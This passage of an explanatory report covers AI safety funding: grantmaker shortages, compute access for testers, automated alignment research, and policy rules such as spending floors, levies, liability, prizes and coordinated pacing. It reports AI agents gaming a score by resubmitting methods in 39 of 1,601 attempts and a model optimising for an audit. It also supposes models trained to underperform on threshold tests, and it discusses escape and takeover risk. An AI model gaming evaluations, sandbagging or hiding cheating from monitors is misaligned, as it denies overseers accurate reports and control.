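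Donors can get faster results by enlarging groups that already have good leaders. Coefficient encouraged Redwood Research to propose bigger plans, then recommended more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with Coefficient's money. This approach works until the leaders run out of time to manage everyone. Resolution hopes to avoid this limit by giving a few research directors control over their own hiring and research, but it has to find people who can do that job.

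### Compute and access to models

Money can ease a shortage of compute faster than a shortage of people, because a group can rent processors or buy model credits within days if they are available. Some donors now pay for compute separately. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient in July 2026 for a compute budget, as well as $22.7 million in October for general support.

Compute still limits what many groups can do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that tests of models' cybersecurity skills are becoming too expensive to build because they use more and more compute. A larger grant would solve that, but not two other problems the article describes. Some outside testers get only days with a model instead of weeks, and they often have to share a single connection that limits how many requests they can send.

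If a developer's connection allows 50 test runs an hour and five testers share it equally, each tester can do 240 runs a day, or 1,200 in five days. That gives each tester a 70% chance of seeing a failure that happens in 0.1% of runs. A 95% chance requires 3,000 runs, which would take twelve and a half days. Ten times the budget would not speed this up, but the developer could fix the problem the same day by raising the limit.

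Money can indirectly help safety groups get access to advanced models by paying for security. Resolution expects developers to withhold their most advanced models from groups with weak security, and argues that a large organisation can spread the cost of good security over many projects. Good security may not be enough, because a government could also help decide who gets access. Resolution's founders could have gained access by joining a developer, but they wanted to pursue different research and be free to speak publicly about bad news.

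### People able to judge proposals

Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers is another limit. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post from May 2026, estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. According to the post, without that person the money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it wants. It had also closed a call for proposals so that staff could spend more time finding founders, which takes more work per dollar than judging applications.

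A commenter on the post objected that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS. He also pointed out that SFF's part-time evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if those evaluators do this well, and that SFF may be doing harm if the job is too hard for them.

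A team leader at Coefficient replied that a good group might still lack money for several reasons. It might be waiting for Coefficient to review it, or Coefficient might have funded it too recently to look again. The group might also want money from other donors, which is scarcer, or its extra work might be useful but fall short of Coefficient's standard. More grantmakers would shorten the wait for review, but they wouldn't make a project good enough to fund or supply other donors' money. So the commenter is probably right that some established groups could use more money now, while Coefficient has a stronger case about projects that don't exist yet.

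An employer advertising jobs also has reason to stress how badly it needs people. But in its September post, Coefficient again named staff time as its main constraint. By 15 October its careers page listed no open roles, according to the bulletin. It may have filled them, or it may have been unable to manage more recruits. In the May discussion, the team leader explained that Coefficient can hire only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers.

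The OpenAI Foundation may have a more severe shortage of grant staff than Coefficient. According to the bulletin, the foundation is expected to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, but only three people on its AI resilience team could be identified. That is about $83 million per person. Coefficient's $1 billion works out at about $23 million for each of the 43 grant staff on its AI teams.

A foundation can move more money with the same staff by making bigger grants. Someone who investigates ten grants a year directs $20 million if the average grant is $2 million, and $100 million if it is $10 million. Coefficient has moved towards bigger grants, and most of the catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million it has ever made date from this year. Bigger grants ease the staffing limit almost immediately, but they favour groups that can handle large sums and make each mistake more expensive.

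Donors can also pay people to evaluate applications part-time. Lightcone Commons charges donors a fee of up to 2% to pay its evaluators. It expects to distribute $45 million in its first round, so the fee would be at most $900,000, or up to $60,000 for each of the 15 evaluators it has confirmed if they share it equally. Part-time evaluation is inexpensive and quick to arrange, but the evaluators mostly choose among existing applications and have little time to create new organisations.

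BlueDot takes five days on average to decide on a rapid grant, and its grants have averaged about $7,200. Its staff grew from 6 to 20 in six months, and it plans to reach about 50 within a year. At least 14 of the 20 had been there for six months or less. Their inexperience matters less than it would for a grant the size of Resolution's, because a poor decision on $7,200 does little damage. But helping more people enter the field increases demand for senior supervisors.

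### Can compute replace researchers?

If AI systems could do alignment research, donors could buy compute instead of waiting years for people to gain experience. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this research on ten problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents saw their scores and one another's results, and could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

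Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents reduced all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

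Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Anthropic's headline comparison on deception also sets the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap, against the average human proposal, which closed 20%. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20%.

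The difference in cost is still large. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 hours of processor time, or $225 at an assumed $3 an hour. The total is about $1,200, the same as eight hours of one researcher's time at the study's rate of $150 an hour. This excludes the cost of scoring the models and designing the system.

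The cost rises quickly for harder problems. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each of 150 methods needed eight processors for 48 hours, the search would take 57,600 processor-hours and cost about $173,000. Automation would then turn a shortage of people into a shortage of compute, and large grants would be very useful.

Another experiment tested whether a weaker AI could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, which probably inflated the model's score. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

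People still had to choose the problems and check that the tests measured them. When the agents worked towards a single test, their improvements didn't carry over to others, so each problem needed several good tests. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. A monitor caught these cases, but Anthropic warns that future models may hide cheating better. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that qualification.

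Much alignment research has no reliable test of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automating such work could produce convincing but badly mistaken assessments of safety, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards an AI for research that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be those that reviewers miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no human would, and copies of one model may repeat the same mistake across many studies that appear to confirm one another. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment a company might already have released a dangerous system by then.

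If AI can run experiments but people must still judge the results, human judgement would stay scarce however much compute donors bought. Suppose a project takes a senior researcher 100 hours, 80 for experiments and 20 for judging what the results mean. If AI takes over all the experiments, the researcher can handle five times as many projects. If AI-generated work takes twice as long to check, the researcher can handle only two and a half times as many, and extra compute can't raise that number.

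Irving co-wrote the warning with Bowkis and colleagues, and Resolution is now making automation one of its main spending priorities. It plans to combine experiments with mathematical theory, so that a false result has to pass two different kinds of check. If the approach works, Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million, but it writes that it is "not confident that automation will work in time".

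## Which funding rules could shift resources towards safety?

Economists, AI researchers and donors have proposed rules that might change how developers divide their own money and compute, which hiring more safety researchers doesn't do. Each proposal targets a different cause of underfunding.

| Rule | Cause of underfunding it addresses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Spending floor | Executives favour work with visible returns | Each developer |
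| Levy | Each developer waits for others to fund shared research | All developers, or all buyers of chips |
| Pooled audit fees | Assessors depend on the clients they assess | All developers, through a central fund |
| Liability and insurance | Much of the harm falls on outsiders | The developer that causes harm, and its insurer |
| Prizes | Useful work has no paying customer | Donors or governments |
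| Coordinated pacing | Rivals overtake a developer that slows down | Developers and customers, through delay |

None of these rules has a long record at frontier developers. The evidence comes from other industries, mathematical models and a few voluntary schemes.

### How much spending could be justified?

How much funding should shift to safety depends on how large the risk is and how well spending reduces it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) combines both factors in an economic model of a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000).

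In the model, society spends money on safety for *T* years, after which the disaster either happens or doesn't. Its probability is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−α*x*),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, *x* is the amount spent and α is how effective the spending is. The first term stays the same whatever anyone spends. The second shrinks as spending rises, quickly at first and then more slowly.

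Jones's baseline is a 1% risk, half of it removable, over ten years. He assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and he places no value on future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
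|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Spending can also fall to nothing. Let *W* be what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of GDP, and let ξ be the fraction of that risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. By Jones's approximation, society should spend nothing if

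ξ*TW* < 1.

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the cut-off. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is 0.3 and the best budget is zero. The best budget is also zero if the spending is a fifth as effective.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in about 65%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year, about 550 times the $566 million of grants counted for 2025.

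Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large figure. They find that even if the risk is about 1%, an estimate they attribute to the AI researcher and sceptic Yann LeCun, society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid it. But that amount is only an upper limit on a research budget, because the research might fail.

There is a good case for spending much less than these models suggest. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety work reduces the risk of extinction, so Jones had to assume a range, and in a third of his simulations the best choice is to spend nothing. His formula also assumes that money converts smoothly into safety, with no shortage of supervisors or founders. At $1 million each, $310 billion a year would pay for 310,000 researchers, far more than the field could find. The model therefore supports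 rapid growth from today's level better than it supports any particular budget, and even the case for growth depends on additional spending reducing the risk at all.

### Spending floors

Requiring a minimum share of spending for safety stops executives from cutting it whenever another team can show quicker returns. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They gave no formula for calculating that third, and their list of research topics includes making AI less biased and more reliable in unfamiliar situations. Both are worthwhile, but companies already do some of this work to improve their products.

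Suppose a developer has a research budget of 100. It spends 10 on safety, 25 on making its products follow instructions and fail less often, and 65 on other capability work. The table shows three ways it could report that a third goes to safety.

| Response to the floor | Actual safety work | Product work counted as safety | Budget counted as research | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
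| Move money to safety | 33.3 | 0 | 100 | 33.3% |
| Relabel product work | 10 | 23.3 | 100 | 33.3% |
| Reclassify 70 of training costs as infrastructure | 10 | 0 | 30 | 33.3% |

The last two responses add no safety work. An auditor could catch the reclassified training costs fairly easily, but relabelled product work is harder to police because much of it does make models somewhat safer.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes requiring developers to use perhaps 25% of their compute for safety research and publish the results and nearly all the code, or donate that compute to outside safety groups. Another 70% would serve outside customers, leaving 5% for capability research. Auditors would check mainly that the company had published the work, so they wouldn't need to decide whether each experiment was really about safety. If a company disguised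 capability research as safety research, it would have to publish that work too, and its competitors could use it.

Requiring publication may deter capability research less than it appears to. Once a floor obliges a company to use the compute for published research, the company can't save money by choosing a different project. It still has reason to choose a capability project if that is worth more to it than a safety project, even after rivals have copied the results. Publication also discourages the most relevant safety experiments, because companies won't want to reveal the design of their newest models. AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions and start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research.

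Companies could evade the customer share too. A developer might pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models, count that as serving a customer, and then buy the data back. The proposal would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations.

These floors are far above current practice. Gan cites an Anthropic measurement that safety took about 6% of the company's research compute during one week of 2026. If research used half of Anthropic's compute, safety's share would be 3% of the total, and a 25% floor would require about eight times as much. Gan also estimates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27–38% of its compute spending went to paying customers, so the 70% minimum would also require a large shift.

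A floor could also be higher in some periods than others. In Gan's model, taking compute from customers to raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Raising the share to 25.8% early on and then returning it to 5% lowers the chance to 52%, for the same loss to customers. Safety knowledge gained early protects for longer, and losing compute matters less to customers while AI models are weaker. The exact percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about risk, including that safety knowledge stays useful as AI models improve.

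Gan's result conflicts with a plan to start the floor at 5% and raise it later, unless regulators finish the trial period before the most dangerous stage begins. A low trial floor now would let regulators learn how companies evade it. OpenAI's 20% pledge is the closest thing to a real test of a floor, and it mainly showed that a floor without outside checks is easy to reinterpret.

### Levies and pooled fees

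A levy collects money from every developer, so none can wait for the others to pay. Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. A 1% levy on OpenAI's 2026 compute budget of about $50 billion would raise about $500 million, nearly as much as all the grants counted for 2025.

A levy on every chip would be simple to collect, but hospitals and universities would pay it too. A levy only on frontier developers would be better targeted, but they could avoid it by training models abroad or renting chips through other companies. If safety compute were exempt, companies could save money by describing product work as safety. At a rate of 10%, a company that did this with $1 billion of product work would save $100 million.

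A developer could also respond to a $500 million levy by cutting its own safety budget by the same amount. Total safety spending would stay the same, though people outside the company would control more of it.

Voluntary company contributions to shared safety research have stayed small. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists several philanthropic donors alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so even the fund's roughly $10 million didn't come from the companies alone. This is consistent with free riding, though the companies may also have preferred to fund research they controlled.

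Pooled audit fees apply the same idea to assurance. Each developer would pay a central body according to its size, and the body would choose the assessors and pay them regardless of their findings. The evidence for this proposal, from the Gujarat pollution experiment, is stronger than for any other rule here. The cost of 144 embedded evaluators is a minor obstacle, and finding that many qualified people would be harder. If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, an invented figure, the total would be $72 million, or $12 million for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord.

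Fees have let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers and decide faster. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund its reviews of new medicines. Rejection doesn't entitle a company to a refund, and the company can't take its application to a more lenient US agency.

However, Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over targets such as review times. The industry as a whole therefore has some influence over the agency's budget and deadlines, even though no single company can punish it for a rejection. An AI regulator with the same arrangement might agree to finish a test in six weeks when it needs twelve. Parliament or Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the fee formula for longer and keeping developers out of talks about how long tests should take. The companies that pay into a central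 fund can also gain control of it, so the rules for appointing its board matter as much as the fees.

Governments could instead pay for some safety work inside the companies. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends giving the US government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. The centre could then organise a group of outside evaluators and sign contracts with developers, for example to subsidise compute for their alignment teams. The subsidy would help a team that is losing out to other teams in its company for chips, but some of the money would replace spending the developer had already planned. A contract could reduce this problem by paying only for compute above the previous year's level.

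### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes, so preventing harm to outsiders can save the company money. Bengio and colleagues want courts to hold developers responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. They argue that this would encourage investment in safety if governments combined it with serious evaluations and required developers to show that their systems are safe.

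A liability rule doesn't tell companies how much to spend on safety or what to spend it on, so they can choose whichever precautions work best. It also has an advantage over a minimum spending requirement, because companies could meet that requirement by relabelling other projects as safety work, but relabelling does nothing to prevent a lawsuit.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can lose no more than it has. Suppose an accident would do $2 trillion of damage and the responsible developer is worth $500 billion. A safety project that lowers the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points saves society an expected $2 billion but saves the developer only $0.5 billion. If the project costs $1 billion, it is worth doing for society, but the developer has no financial reason to do it. A developer could widen the gap by putting risky work in a subsidiary with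 few assets. If the accident killed everyone, there would be no lawsuits.

Compulsory insurance would make more money available for victims and give insurers a reason to inspect developers' work, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Insurers can also offer lower premiums to safer companies. If a developer bought $10 billion of cover and the insurer expected a 1% chance of paying out in full each year, the premium would be at least $100 million, and a 20% discount would save the developer at least $20 million. That could pay for better monitoring, but it is a tiny fraction of a compute bill in the billions.

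Insurers need past claims to set prices, and AI catastrophes have none. They may respond by excluding the worst cases, leaving developers covered for faulty advice and data breaches but not for an engineered virus. Developers could also choose the insurer that scrutinised them least. Liability and insurance therefore suit frequent, traceable harm, where companies already have the strongest commercial reasons to spend. They are less useful for supporting research on dangers that would bankrupt everyone involved.

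### Prizes

A donor can use a prize to pay for a result without choosing in advance who should produce it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that meets a set standard once someone develops it. Such a commitment could help a company that wanted to build secure testing equipment but wasn't sure anyone would buy it.

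The *ai safety funder bulletin* describes a Survival and Flourishing Fund prize of $5–20 million for people who initiate "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" inspections between frontier developers before the developers deploy their models. Staff from one company would help inspect another under independent supervision, looking for dangers such as a model escaping from its test environment. The prize has no deadline or formal application, but people can ask beforehand whether a plan would qualify. The fund will also consider grants to help them prepare.

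Those grants matter because a prize pays only after the work is done. An organiser who spends $2 million for a 20% chance of winning $5 million would lose $1 million on average. With a $20 million prize, the same attempt would gain $2 million on average, but a small non-profit might still be unable to risk the $2 million stake.

The prize is too small to change a large developer's finances, so it is more likely to work by paying outsiders to negotiate an inspection the companies were already willing to consider. Peer inspectors know where models fail and would enjoy finding a rival's mistakes. However, two companies might agree to inspect each other leniently, or arrange a brief tour that technically counted as an inspection. The supervisor must be able to reject such an inspection and publish the reason.

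Joint inspections might also expose trade secrets and raise legal problems about cooperation between competitors. The prize was still open when the bulletin described it in November, so there is no evidence yet on whether it leads to inspections that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

### Coordinated pacing

Pacing is meant to lower the cost of safety by making all developers slow down at the same time. Suppose a three-month delay would save a developer $2 billion in expected accident costs but cost it $1 billion in postponed sales. If it waits alone, it also loses $5 billion as customers leave for rivals, for a net loss of $4 billion. If all developers wait, none loses customers to the others, and each gains $1 billion. Jones compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts in its own interest and all end up worse off.

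In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were most worried about AI systems that speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, compared the danger to a runaway nuclear reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman also said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

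Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for using the time gained by slowing down for safety research, as Gan notes. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed starting with embedded outside evaluators, followed by coordination within the industry and then cooperation between countries. That order makes sense because companies are unlikely to keep an agreement to slow down unless someone can check what the others are doing.

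The Institute for Progress examined the letter and found evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It proposes that the government and industry agree in advance on thresholds for severe risk. If a developer's automated research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage the developer to move compute and staff to other work, such as research on model safety, defences against AI-enabled attacks, or more services and applications for customers. Even then, AI might still advance much faster than it does today.

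The thresholds would avoid slowing development before there was good reason to. But a developer could follow the plan while moving every freed chip to customers and none to safety. If the aim is more safety research as well as more time, pacing needs to be paired with a minimum allocation to safety or a grant. Fist, Khan and colleagues also admit in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

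A limit on risk would tie a developer's speed to safety more closely than compute shares would, but it would be easier to abuse. AI Futures Project gives the example of a maximum 1% risk of catastrophe per company per month, as judged by several outside assessors. A developer could then move faster by making its systems safer, which would give it a commercial reason to fund safety work. The group concedes that 1% is an extremely high risk to allow, that assessors would have to make subjective judgements, and that companies would press them for lower estimates. A hostile government could also use those judgements to punish a company it disliked.

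**Enforcement.** During a pause, companies could generate training data for later or find ways to run existing models more cheaply, then advance quickly when it ended. They might also train models to do badly on the tests that trigger a limit. AI Futures Project thinks auditors with employee-level access, legal penalties and protected whistleblowers would be enough within the United States. An agreement between countries would be much harder to check, and the Institute for Progress wants the government to start developing verification technology now.

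**Antitrust law.** Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, even for good motives. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes developers' fears that working together would bring investigations, and quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on what the law allows. Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic has raised. Guidance from regulators could make joint safety research and inspections less legally risky. A law that imposed the same limits on every developer would reduce the legal risk further, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement.

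A US slowdown could let Chinese developers catch up. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to close it if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn much from American models. That would allow a temporary slowdown, which companies could use to improve their security against theft. The estimate is uncertain, so a government that relied on it would need to notice quickly if it was wrong. Restraint by both countries would last longer, but each would want proof that the other was complying.

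**Lost benefits.** Slower AI progress could delay new medicines and economic growth. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) calculates that even quite cautious people might accept a 25% risk of extinction from AI if it would otherwise halve death rates. The calculation counts dying from cancer and dying from AI equally.

The same reasoning can favour a delay. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. If AI would halve that number, waiting a year would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the population. On a simple count of lives, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, but counting lost economic growth would weaken it.

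In the AI Futures Project's example, a well-run risk limit cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%. Anyone who finds that plausible should readily accept a year's delay, but someone who thinks the total risk is 0.1% should reject the delay even if it would eliminate the risk.
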